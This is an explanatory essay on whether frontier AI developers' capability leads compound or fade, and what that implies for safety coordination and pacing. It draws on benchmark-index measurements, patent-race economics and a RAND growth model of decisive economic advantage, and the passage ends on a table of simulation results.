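# When leads in frontier AI reinforce themselves, and what that means for safety coordination

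## What a lead is, and when it reinforces itself

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few companies build them, and three of those companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) have traded the top position for several years. People who study the industry disagree about what a lead does for the company that holds it. In most technologies, rivals copy the leader and the lead wears away. AI may be different, because a good model brings in money and data and can do some of the research for its successor, so being ahead might itself help a company get further ahead.

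Whether a lead reinforces itself affects safety. A company can stop and test if it expects a short delay to do little harm to its position, but it has a strong reason to press on if it expects never to recover the lost ground.

### How developers make a frontier model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a large neural network until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Developers track this stage with pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Pretraining needs text, researchers who can find better methods, and a great deal of training compute, meaning the arithmetic operations that specialised chips perform during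 training.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. This stage also uses many chips, and it needs a large supply of tasks that can be graded reliably.

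Work done after pretraining has become more important. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve almost twice as fast in 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with the labs' heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing is weak evidence that these caused the speedup, but the International AI Safety Report 2026 also attributes improvements increasingly to work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

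The company then deploys the model, running it for customers and for its own staff. Every answer uses chips and electricity, which limits how much of the model the company can sell. Deployment also brings in revenue and usage data, and the model can work on research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. A flywheel is a loop in which a better model brings in something that improves the next model. Flywheels are the main reason to suspect that leads in AI might reinforce themselves.

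### Measuring the gap

The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between two developers' best models at one moment. The time lead is how long the follower takes to reach the level the leader has now.

Both need a yardstick, and a single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) makes a poor one. Weak models all score near zero on it, and a few years later strong models all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining more than 50 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current version. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

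expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast scores change with capability around that point. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from benchmark scores, without using release dates or compute, so the method does not build in the upward trend that the index shows.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, and it notes that only differences between models are meaningful. A rise from 145 to 150 takes the expected score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI from 48% to 72%. On WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, the same rise adds only ten percentage points.

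First and second place were also five points apart in early November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2, against the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Converting that gap into time requires a rate of progress. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equals a little over four months, provided the follower improves as fast as the frontier. Another way to measure a lead is to find when the leaders were at the follower's current level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the previous month's issue of *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) level in cybersecurity with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

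A leader's capability gap can grow while its time lead stays the same. Models without the reasoning step improved by about 6 points a year, and at that rate a follower half a year behind trails by 3 points. At 14 points a year, the same half-year lag is a gap of 7 points.

A small gap on the index may not reflect a real difference in capability. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The choice of tasks can also change the order. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but puts Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164. A model's score can also change between publications, as Astra's has, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive. Finally, developers can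 tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind open-weight models are.

### Large, lasting and self-reinforcing leads

A lead can be large without lasting, and it can last for years without growing. A self-reinforcing lead is one that causes its own growth, because being ahead speeds the leader up relative to the follower. The simplest way to keep these ideas apart is an equation for how the gap g changes over time:

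dg/dt = λg

The gap changes at a rate of λ times its own size, so a gap that starts at g₀ is g₀e^(λt) after t years. It grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative.

If λ is negative, the lead fades. This happens through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to followers through publication, staff moves, imitation or theft. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses a term of this form within a larger model and gives λ = −0.14 a year as an example. At that rate, the lead halves in about five years (ln 2 / 0.14 ≈ 4.95). If λ is positive, the lead compounds, and at +0.14 a year it doubles in about five years. If λ is zero, the lead stays constant.

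The sign of λ can't be inferred from the size of the lead today. A 20-point lead that fades at 0.14 a year and a 2-point lead that grows at 0.14 a year will both be about 6 points after a little over eight years, and from then on the second lead will be larger. Sytsma makes the same distinction. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance, and he treats this as different in kind from a big head start.

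Patents and exclusive contracts help to show what self-reinforcement adds. A patent stops rivals from copying an invention, so it weakens diffusion and moves a negative λ towards zero. It preserves the lead, but it does nothing to make the holder's next invention come sooner. An exclusive supply of chips can do somewhat more, because it may give the leader a steady push every year. Writing that push as φ, the equation becomes

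dg/dt = φ + λg

With φ at 1.4 points a year and λ at −0.14, the gap climbs towards 10 points and levels off, because at that size diffusion removes as much each year as the contract adds. If the contract ends, the lead decays. So a lead can widen for years without being self-reinforcing. One test is to imagine the two companies swapping positions while the contract stays where it is. If λ is positive, whichever company is in front pulls away, whereas if the growth comes from φ, the company with the contract regains its lead even from behind.

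Anyone who claims that a lead is growing needs to say on which scale, because a lead can be constant on one scale and growing on another. Suppose two developers stay exactly five points apart on the index, so that λ is zero. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the organisation METR, which is how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete by itself. If that relation held, a follower that managed one-hour tasks when the leader managed two-hour tasks would later manage ten-hour tasks when the leader managed twenty-hour tasks. The ratio would be unchanged, but the difference would have grown tenfold. Sytsma works with ratios, by taking the gap between logarithms.

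Much of the older argument about AI races is essentially about the sign of λ. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" built on this idea, in which AI systems take over AI research, after which any gap can only widen, ever faster. One of its examples is a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch.

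The opposing view is that every lead eventually erodes as the technology spreads, and that only the speed is uncertain. This view has some historical support. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay that accompanies Sytsma's report of the same title, notes that Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded. However, neither technology could do research on its own successor, so these precedents are weakest against the dominance doctrine's most specific claim, which is about AI that can.

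### Four ways the race can go

With more than two developers, there is more than one gap to track. Two gaps are enough to separate the outcomes that the economic models and the evidence must distinguish.

| Outcome | Gap between first and second place | Gap between the leading group and the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pulls away | Grows | Grows |
| A small group pulls away while its members swap places | Stays small and often reverses | Grows |
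| Newcomers repeatedly overtake the leaders | Often reverses | Never lasts, because outsiders break in |
| All converge | Shrinks | Shrinks |

The second outcome is easy to overlook because a change of leader looks like evidence that no lead can last. Leapfrogging, in which a follower overtakes the leader, happens in both the second and third outcomes, but they differ in where the new leader comes from.

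The lead can change hands even when leads reinforce themselves. Under dg/dt = λg alone, the follower never passes the leader, whatever the value of λ. Overtaking takes a shock from outside the equation, such as a new training method or an unusually successful model. Suppose λ is +0.14 for every developer. Self-reinforcement then widens a one-point lead by only about 0.15 points in a year, while single releases in the first half of 2026 raised the record by roughly one to three points each. Shocks of that size easily reorder the companies at the front. But a developer 20 points behind falls back another 3 points in the same year, and one lucky release will not close that gap.

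The record fits the second outcome in one respect. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a new high on the index: ten from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Companies often replaced their own models at the top, so only five of the 12 changes of leading model also changed the leading developer. No outsider took first place, even though the median stay at the top since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks, by Epoch AI's count.

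It is much less clear whether the group is pulling away from everyone else. In January 2025 the best model from outside the three companies, the Chinese lab DeepSeek's R1, was about 3 points below the record. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 was less than a point below it, well within the margin of error. A year later the best outside model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about 5 points below. The gap shrank and then grew, but three measurements are too few to establish a trend, so both the second and the fourth outcomes remain possible.

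### What a developer stands to lose by slowing down

Suppose a leading developer spends three months on extra safety work while its rivals carry on. At the recent pace of the frontier, it loses about 3.5 points. If λ is −0.14, diffusion then helps it catch up, and five years later the pause accounts for less than 2 points of difference. If λ is +0.14, the same pause, with the same safety benefit, accounts for 7 points after five years and 14 after ten.

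A separate RAND model of the race centres on this trade-off. In it, each side decides whether to accelerate by weighing the advantage it expects from moving first against the dangers it perceives, including losing control of the system and misuse by people seeking weapons of mass destruction. Because the decision depends on expected rather than actual advantage, a company that wrongly believes its lead will compound has the same reason to hurry as one that is right.

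In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that each lab commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and welcoming work on shared measures. Such proposals aim at pacing, the deliberate limiting of the speed of frontier development across several developers. How many developers would have to take part depends on whether leads reinforce themselves. Three companies could pace the frontier by themselves if everyone else were falling steadily behind, but if newcomers can overtake them, an agreement among the three would soon stop covering the most capable models.

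## When race models predict lasting dominance and when they predict overtaking

An equation such as dg/dt = λg takes the sign of λ as given. Since about 1980, economists who study competition between small numbers of firms have tried to explain what determines that sign. They usually model a patent race, in which firms spend on research and the first to make a discovery wins the exclusive right to sell it. In these models, a lead tends to grow if the leader has more reason to spend than the follower, and to shrink if the follower has more.

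The models differ on which firm that is, mostly because they assume different things about how research works and what each firm has to lose. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field, Gilbert (2006) concludes that each model makes clear predictions and that what matters is knowing which one suits a given market.

### What an incumbent will pay to stay alone

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery set out the best-known case for lasting dominance. In their model, an incumbent monopolist and a would-be entrant both want the patent on a new technology, and the firm that spends more on research is certain to get it.

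Suppose a monopoly earns 100 and two rivals sharing the market earn 30 each. The entrant earns nothing now, so it will pay up to 30 for the patent. The incumbent keeps 100 if it wins and drops to 30 if it loses, so it will pay up to 70. It can win by spending slightly more than 30, leaving it almost 70 after paying for the patent.

The two limits differ by 40, the profit that competition would destroy (100 − 60). The incumbent therefore outbids the entrant whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together. It doesn't need better researchers, and it may not even use the new technology. The advantage disappears if the invention makes the old technology worthless. The winner then gets the whole market and the loser gets nothing, so both firms are willing to pay the same amount.

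Blocking an entrant is much harder if there are several ways into the market. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, considers the case where any one of several patents would let the entrant in. To keep the entrant out, the incumbent has to buy them all, at 30 each. Two patents cost 60, less than the 70 the incumbent stands to lose, but three cost 90, so it does better to let the entrant in. If new routes open every year, the incumbent also has to keep paying. This is a serious problem for applying the model to AI, since no single patent controls access to the frontier.

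Incumbents also have a free-rider problem, because each would prefer that another pay to keep an entrant out. Suppose three incumbents earn 25 each, and that if a fourth firm enters, all four will earn 18. Entry would cost the incumbents 21 in total, more than the 18 an entrant would be willing to pay, but it would cost each of them only 7, so none will outbid the entrant alone. Vickers finds that a joint venture can solve this problem, but that incumbents have an incentive to form one only if the new technology isn't a major improvement on what they have.

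Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that the original argument depends on an unstated assumption that the winner can't sell the patent. If sales are possible, an entrant that wins can sell the patent to the incumbent for, say, 50. The patent is then worth 50 to both firms, and the one that does research more cheaply wins. Gilbert and Newbery reply that firms able to trade patents could also trade the inputs to research, in which case the incumbent might buy the entrant's superior methods before the race begins. Vickers mostly agrees with them, because he expects competition law to block a sale that creates a monopoly.

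### Why a leader may hold back

A monopolist also has a reason to do less research than a newcomer. If its present product is worth 100 and a better one would be worth 120, it gains only 20 by innovating, whereas a newcomer that takes the whole market gains 120. Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect. It doesn't reduce the incumbent's incentive to bid in Gilbert and Newbery's auction, because the incumbent loses its old profits anyway if the entrant outbids it.

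Jennifer Reinganum brought the effect back in 1983 by making success uncertain. In her model a firm's research spending buys a success rate, meaning a chance per year of making the discovery. The discovery displaces the old product, and whoever makes it first takes the market. Let V be the value of winning and W the value to a firm of still being in the race. Winning exchanges W for V, so each firm increases its research until

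marginal cost of a higher success rate = V − W

The value of winning, V, is the same for both firms, but the value of still being in the race, W, is larger for the incumbent because it keeps selling its old product until one of them succeeds. The incumbent therefore has less to gain by ending the race, so it does less research and is less likely than the challenger to win.

The replacement effect is stronger in a slow race, because the incumbent has more old profit to protect. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the discount rate is 10% a year, and the incumbent's old product earns 5 a year. If a success rate of x costs 100x² a year, solving the model gives rates of about 0.33 for the incumbent and 0.35 for the challenger. The race then lasts about a year and a half on average, and the challenger wins 52% of the time. If research is ten times as expensive, the race lasts about 14 years on average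 and the challenger wins 59% of the time. The best AI model has typically held first place for only weeks, so the replacement effect is probably weak at the frontier, because a developer that delays a new model to protect the old one is likely to lose the old one's customers to a competitor.

Reinganum attributed her disagreement with Gilbert and Newbery to uncertainty. Vickers thinks this is only part of the explanation, because the models also differ in who moves first. In Reinganum's model the firms choose their research at the same time, and an incumbent that could commit to a large programme beforehand might still deter the challenger. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* develops this idea. If the incumbent can commit first and anybody is free to enter the race, the replacement effect disappears and the incumbent invests more than any outsider. Outsiders keep entering until the next one would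 gain nothing by joining, so if the incumbent did less research, others would fill the gap and its old profits would last no longer.

The replacement effect is also weaker if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one. The incumbent then has a monopoly to defend, as in the 100/30/30 example. Gilbert reports that it is easy to construct cases in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate.

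### When a small lead ends the race

In Reinganum's model, past research doesn't improve a firm's chance of success. A firm that has worked on the problem for ten years is as likely to succeed tomorrow as one that started today and spends the same amount, so neither can be ahead in the research itself. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines what happens when research is cumulative.

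In their starkest example, both firms work at the same fixed pace, and each firm's chance of discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. The market can repay one firm's research but not two firms' research from start to finish. One firm starts slightly earlier.

The follower then gives up at once, however small the leader's head start. The leader will always have a little more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. After that, the leader will never quit, so the follower, which would still lose money by continuing, will have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never starts, even though discovery is partly a matter of luck and it would have had an almost even chance of winning.

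This result depends on the follower having no way to get in front. It changes if research has two stages, such as finding a workable concept and then developing it. A less experienced firm may get lucky, finish the first stage early and become the favourite, and the former leader may then quit. This possibility gives followers a reason to compete, at least for a while. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that a follower needs some hope of becoming the favourite to stay in the race, and that a good chance of winning isn't enough.

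Delayed information also permits leapfrogging. In their third example, a firm must take a fixed number of steps to make the discovery. In each period it can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It sees what its rival did last period but not what the rival is doing now. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then takes one step per period. Firms that are level both take two steps per period if they are close enough to the finish to justify the cost.

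If the gap is one step, both firms randomize. The follower would run and catch up if the leader always walked, but would quit if the leader always ran, and the leader would then have no reason to run. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5, two steps cost 20, and the leader has one step left while the follower has two. In equilibrium, the leader runs 60% of the time and the follower quits 70% of the time. The follower draws level only if it runs while the leader walks, which happens 12% of the time, and it wins half of those ties. A one-step lead this close to the finish therefore gives the leader a 94% chance of winning.

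Shortening the delay before firms learn of each other's moves helps the leader. If the delay is halved, the follower competes only when it is within half a step, and as the delay approaches zero, any lead is enough to end the race. AI developers learn about a rival's progress mainly when the rival releases a model, so they have room to catch up unnoticed. Shared measures of progress, like those that pacing proposals rely on, would reduce that room. In this model, that would make a lead more secure, a side effect that supporters of pacing may or may not want.

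### Which firm works harder during the race

A follower that stays in the race may still put in less effort than the leader. Christopher Harris and John Vickers wrote a series of papers on this in the 1980s, and Vickers's thesis contains a version simple enough to solve by hand. It is a tug of war: the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. Each firm's effort is its chance per unit of time of completing a stage, and the cost of effort rises with its square. The solution gives these values, with effort scaled so that two level firms each exert 100:

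| Leader's margin (stages) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader completes the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 89% |

Both firms reduce their effort as the gap widens, but the follower does so much faster, so the leader tends to pull away. The lead reinforces itself here only because the follower is discouraged, not because being ahead makes the leader's research more productive.

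Vickers also solves a race to a fixed finish, in which each firm must complete three stages. A firm with one stage left, facing a rival with two left, exerts about one and a half times the rival's effort and wins about 80% of the time. Competition is again most intense when the firms are close together, and how close a firm is to its rival can matter more than how close it is to the finish. A leader with two stages left works harder against a rival with three left than it would if it had only one left.

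There is some evidence that people don't behave this way. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Zizzo had people play Harris and Vickers's 1987 model in a laboratory. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, offers a theoretical reason why a follower might work harder. In his model a firm's success rate h depends on its current effort u and on the stock of knowledge z it has built up:

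h = au + bz^ψ

The stock of knowledge grows with effort and may decay as the firm forgets. The numbers a and b set how much present and past effort matter, respectively. Extra knowledge has diminishing returns if ψ is below 1 and increasing returns if ψ is above 1. If b is zero, past research is useless and the model reduces to the kind Reinganum used.

If b is positive, a firm with plenty of knowledge has a good chance of success even if it does little new work, so it can slow down, while the follower can't. Doraszelski solves the model numerically and finds that the follower eventually works harder than the leader. With diminishing returns, it does so throughout the race, according to Gilbert's summary. With increasing returns, it may work less at first because a small stock of knowledge isn't yet worth much. Doraszelski cites the race to sequence the human genome, which Celera Genomics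 entered as the underdog in 1998. The publicly funded Human Genome Project sped up in response, but by his account Celera still finished a draft first in 2000.

Even if the follower works harder and narrows the gap, the leader's larger stock of knowledge may keep it the favourite. The model also assumes that past research keeps producing chances of success without further spending. Doraszelski gives the example of a laboratory waiting for results from bacterial cultures it has already started. An AI developer gets something like this from long training runs already under way, but much of its advantage consists of methods and staff that produce nothing unless it keeps spending.

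### Whether unequal firms become more unequal

Most patent races end with a single discovery, but firms in a continuing industry compete for one improvement after another, and each result changes what they compete for next. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) found that the gap between two such firms tends to move in whichever direction increases their joint payoff.

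It may seem odd that rivals would end up serving their joint interest, but it follows from what each has at stake. Suppose that the next success will move the gap from g to g + 1 if the leader achieves it, and to g − 1 if the follower does. Let L and F be the values of being leader and follower at each gap. The leader has more at stake if

L(g + 1) − L(g − 1) > F(g − 1) − F(g + 1)

Moving the terms around gives

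L(g + 1) + F(g + 1) > L(g − 1) + F(g − 1)

So the leader has the stronger incentive exactly when the two firms' joint profits are higher with the wider gap. The 100/30/30 example is the extreme case, with joint profits of 100 if the entrant stays out and 60 if it enters.

Joint profits depend on how fiercely the firms compete for customers. Suppose two level firms undercut each other until they earn 10 each, while a clear leader would earn 60 and its follower nothing. The firms earn more in total when one is ahead, 60 against 20, so the leader pulls away. If competition is gentler, level firms might earn 40 each, and a leader and follower 65 and 10. Total profits are then higher when the firms are level, 80 against 75, and the follower has the stronger incentive. In his thesis, Vickers reaches the same conclusion for a sequence of patents where each winner becomes the technological leader.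 The leader wins every race when price competition is so intense that the cheaper producer takes the market, but the firms can take turns winning if competition is softer and improvements are modest.

Research costs matter too, because they reduce the firms' joint payoff. If both firms spend heavily on research when the race is close and less when the gap is wide, the saving pushes towards a wider gap. Budd and colleagues also show that expectations about effort can be self-fulfilling, so there may be equilibria in which the follower works harder than the leader even though every other force favours the leader.

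Intense rivalry among AI developers today doesn't guarantee that they will stay close in capability. If competition between near-identical models pushes prices down to the cost of running them, while a clearly better model can sell for much more, the leader has more to gain from widening the gap than the follower has from closing it.

### Experience, forgetting and changes of technology

Firms also learn by producing. Aircraft makers, for example, need fewer hours of labour for each successive plane of the same type. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms whose costs fall as they sell more. Each sale is worth more to a firm than its price, because it makes the next unit cheaper to produce and denies the rival the same experience. The leader is more likely to win the next sale if the firms care either very little or a great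 deal about the future, though the paper constructs intermediate cases in which this fails. The advantage is also temporary in the model, because costs eventually stop falling and a follower that keeps selling reaches the same minimum.

Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, found that forgetting can strengthen a lead rather than erode it. A firm that loses sales also loses know-how, so a leader that takes sales from its rival can raise the rival's costs as well as lower its own. This gives the leader a reason to keep cutting prices to defend its position. Depending on how fast firms learn and forget, the industry may settle into mild leadership or near-total dominance, and the same conditions can sometimes support more than one outcome.

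Experience can also hold a leader back when the technology changes. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) uses this to explain why economic leadership passes from one country to another. Suppose producers in the leading country have reached a productivity of 10 with the old technology, and those in a lagging country have reached 5. A new technology starts at 7 and will reach 20 with practice. Producers in the leading country would lose by switching today, so they keep the old technology. The lagging country, where wages are lower, switches, gains experience and eventually overtakes the leader.

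This kind of overtaking requires that experience with the old technology help little with the new one, and that the new technology look worse at first to those who are good at the old one. It also requires producers to be shortsighted. In the model, experience benefits a whole national industry, so no single producer has a reason to accept a loss now for what everyone will learn. An AI laboratory keeps much of what it learns, so a far-sighted one would compare 10 with 20.

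A single company may still hesitate if it doesn't know how good the new technology will become. *Strategic experimentation and disruptive technological change* (Schivardi and Schneider, 2008) models an established firm and a start-up that can each improve either the old or the new technology while they learn how good the new one is. The start-up is more likely to end up dominant if the new technology performs poorly at first. Reasoning models look like a counterexample in AI, because OpenAI, already among the leaders, released the first prominent one in September 2024. Much of its earlier experience also carried over, because developers build reasoning models by further training pretrained ones.

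### Where AI developers depart from the models

The prediction that a small lead ends the race depends on there being a finish line. Firms reason backwards from the final discovery, and without one the follower may never reach a point where it must give up. Frontier AI has had no finish line so far. But a developer might believe that one is coming, for instance when AI can take over AI research. Its incentives would then resemble those in the patent models, even if the belief is wrong.

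A follower in a patent race quits when it expects to lose money, and the loser typically gets nothing. By contrast, an AI developer in second or third place still has customers, and investors or a government may fund it through years of losses. With more than two developers, one that falls behind one rival may still be ahead of others, and a leader's efforts to hold off its closest competitor may do nothing to stop a third developer.

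Patent models generally assume that the winner can exclude imitators. Doraszelski allows for spillovers, the benefits that a leader's research brings to its rivals, by giving the loser a payoff from imitation that is smaller than the winner's, which makes being first worth less. But weak legal protection doesn't always help followers. Gilbert describes a case in which any two firms with the same technology would compete the price down to cost. A second inventor could never recover its research spending, so nobody follows the first, which has a monopoly without a patent. Several companies have spent heavily to match existing AI models, which suggests that they expect the profits to survive some competition or have other reasons to take part.

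For AI, the most important omission in nearly all these patent models is that knowledge can speed up further research. In them, a leader pulls away because it has more to gain by trying or because its rival becomes discouraged. The leader's knowledge may bring the discovery closer, but it doesn't help the firm learn faster. An AI model that helps design its successor does speed up learning, and the strongest claims about self-reinforcing leads in AI rest on this effect. RAND's growth model includes it. Patent models also leave out the possibility of gaining speed by neglecting safety, which a separate group of models adds.

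With those limits in mind, the conditions push in these directions:

| Condition | Model | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| One firm alone earns more than two firms earn together | Gilbert and Newbery; Budd and colleagues | Towards lasting dominance, unless rivals have many ways in |
| Research progress is cumulative | Fudenberg and colleagues; Doraszelski | Towards dominance if the follower can't get in front; towards catching up if the leader can coast on what it knows |
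| Rivals see each other's progress quickly | Fudenberg and colleagues | Towards dominance; delays allow leapfrogging |
| The new product displaces the leader's own profits | Reinganum | Towards overtaking, especially in slow races |
| Experience carries over to the next technology | Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon | Towards dominance; towards overtaking if it doesn't carry over |
| Rivals can use the leader's discoveries | Doraszelski, with imitation | Away from dominance, because being first is worth less |

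## A growth model with thresholds for decisive advantage

In the RAND model that Sytsma published in February 2026, being ahead makes the leader more productive, and the lead lasts if those gains exceed what the leader loses through diffusion. The model leaves out the incentives that drive the patent models, and nobody in it decides how hard to compete.

The competitors are two economic blocs, which could be single countries or groups of allies. The model assumes that both have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a human can do.

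### Three gaps and the income they produce

Sytsma tracks the leader's advantage in technology (how capable its AI is), deployment (how much work the AI does in the economy) and hardware (the chips, data centres and energy available to run it). Each gap is a difference between logarithms, so it stands for a ratio. At a gap of 0.69 the leader has twice as much as the follower, and at 4.6 it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change as follows:

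dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

Here Δx is the technology gap, Δz the deployment gap, Δh the hardware gap and Δy the income gap. The letter after each λ is only a label. The table shows the ranges Sytsma uses in his simulations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
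| λx | How fast the technology gap grows or fades by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap fades by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap fades by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
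| μ | How much extra income speeds up hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The minimum in the first equation means that a bloc learns only from AI it actually runs. If the leader wants to deploy more than its hardware can support, the τ term reduces deployment.

Income per person depends on capital k, technology X and the amount of AI labour per person, a:

y = k^0.3 × [X(1 + ηa)]^0.7

The productivity of AI labour relative to human labour is η. Humans and AI simply add up, so one person and three equally productive AI workers do the work of four people. Deployment z is the logarithm of 1 + ηa. In logarithms, the income gap is therefore

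Δy = 0.3Δk + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

where Δk is the gap in capital. If investment responds quickly, capital grows in line with productivity and the income gap is just Δx + Δz. If it responds slowly, 70% of a new productivity gap shows up in income at once and the rest follows as the leader builds up capital. With depreciation of 10% a year, half of the remainder takes about ten years to arrive. Slow investment delays the income gap, but it can't rescue a follower if the technology and deployment gaps are growing by themselves.

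### When a lead outruns diffusion

Once the head start is over, φ, ξ and ψ are zero. If hardware is plentiful, only technology and deployment matter, and the lead fades if both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

The second condition compares a feedback loop with the forces that shrink the lead. A technology gap of 1 sustains a deployment gap of ρ/(−λz), the size at which the deployment gap closes as fast as technology widens it. Each year, that deployment gap adds βρ/(−λz) to the technology gap, while diffusion removes −λx. The lead reinforces itself if βρ is greater than λxλz. This can happen even if knowledge leaks steadily to the follower and AI does nothing to speed up AI research.

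If λx is positive, the second condition always fails, because λz is negative and so their product is negative. In the ranges Sytsma uses, the first condition therefore never decides the outcome by itself. Any positive λx makes the lead grow.

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "development flywheel", technology and deployment gaps both fade at 0.2 a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The loop is far stronger than the decay, since βρ is 0.81 and the product of the two decay rates is 0.04. When the decay rates are equal, the log gap eventually grows at λ + √(βρ) a year, which here is −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, so it doubles every year. Doubling a log gap means squaring the income ratio, so a leader that is 10% richer would be a little over twice as rich after three years and more than 400 times as rich after six.

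In the "scaling wall" case, both gaps decay at 0.25 a year, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the decay rates (0.0625) now exceeds βρ (0.005), so the log gap shrinks at about 0.18 a year and halves in just under four years.

The flywheel case can't keep up its pace, because deployment outgrows hardware. If nothing held deployment back, the hardware gap would settle at only about 22% of the deployment gap. Once hardware is the limit, the leader can learn more only by adding hardware, and it pays for hardware out of its higher income. With fast investment, this loop makes the lead grow if

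βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma calls the result a hardware moat. The μ appears on the right because hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware and offsets some of the decay. In the flywheel case, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the condition holds easily (0.09 against 0.02). The lead still compounds, but at about 0.15 a year instead of 0.7, so the log gap takes about four and a half years to double.

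Scarce hardware can also stop a lead from compounding. In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, all three gaps fade at 0.15 a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The log gap would grow at about 0.13 a year if hardware were plentiful, but when hardware is scarce it shrinks by only about 2% a year and would take roughly 30 years to halve. The lead is technically temporary, but few governments or companies would plan on it ending.

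### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with either fast or slow investment, and followed each pair of blocs for 20 years. He counted a run as convergent if the parameters made the lead fade. He also recorded how often the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower, which would require growing about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades.

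| Head start | Convergent, fast / slow investment | Hundredfold income gap, fast / slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

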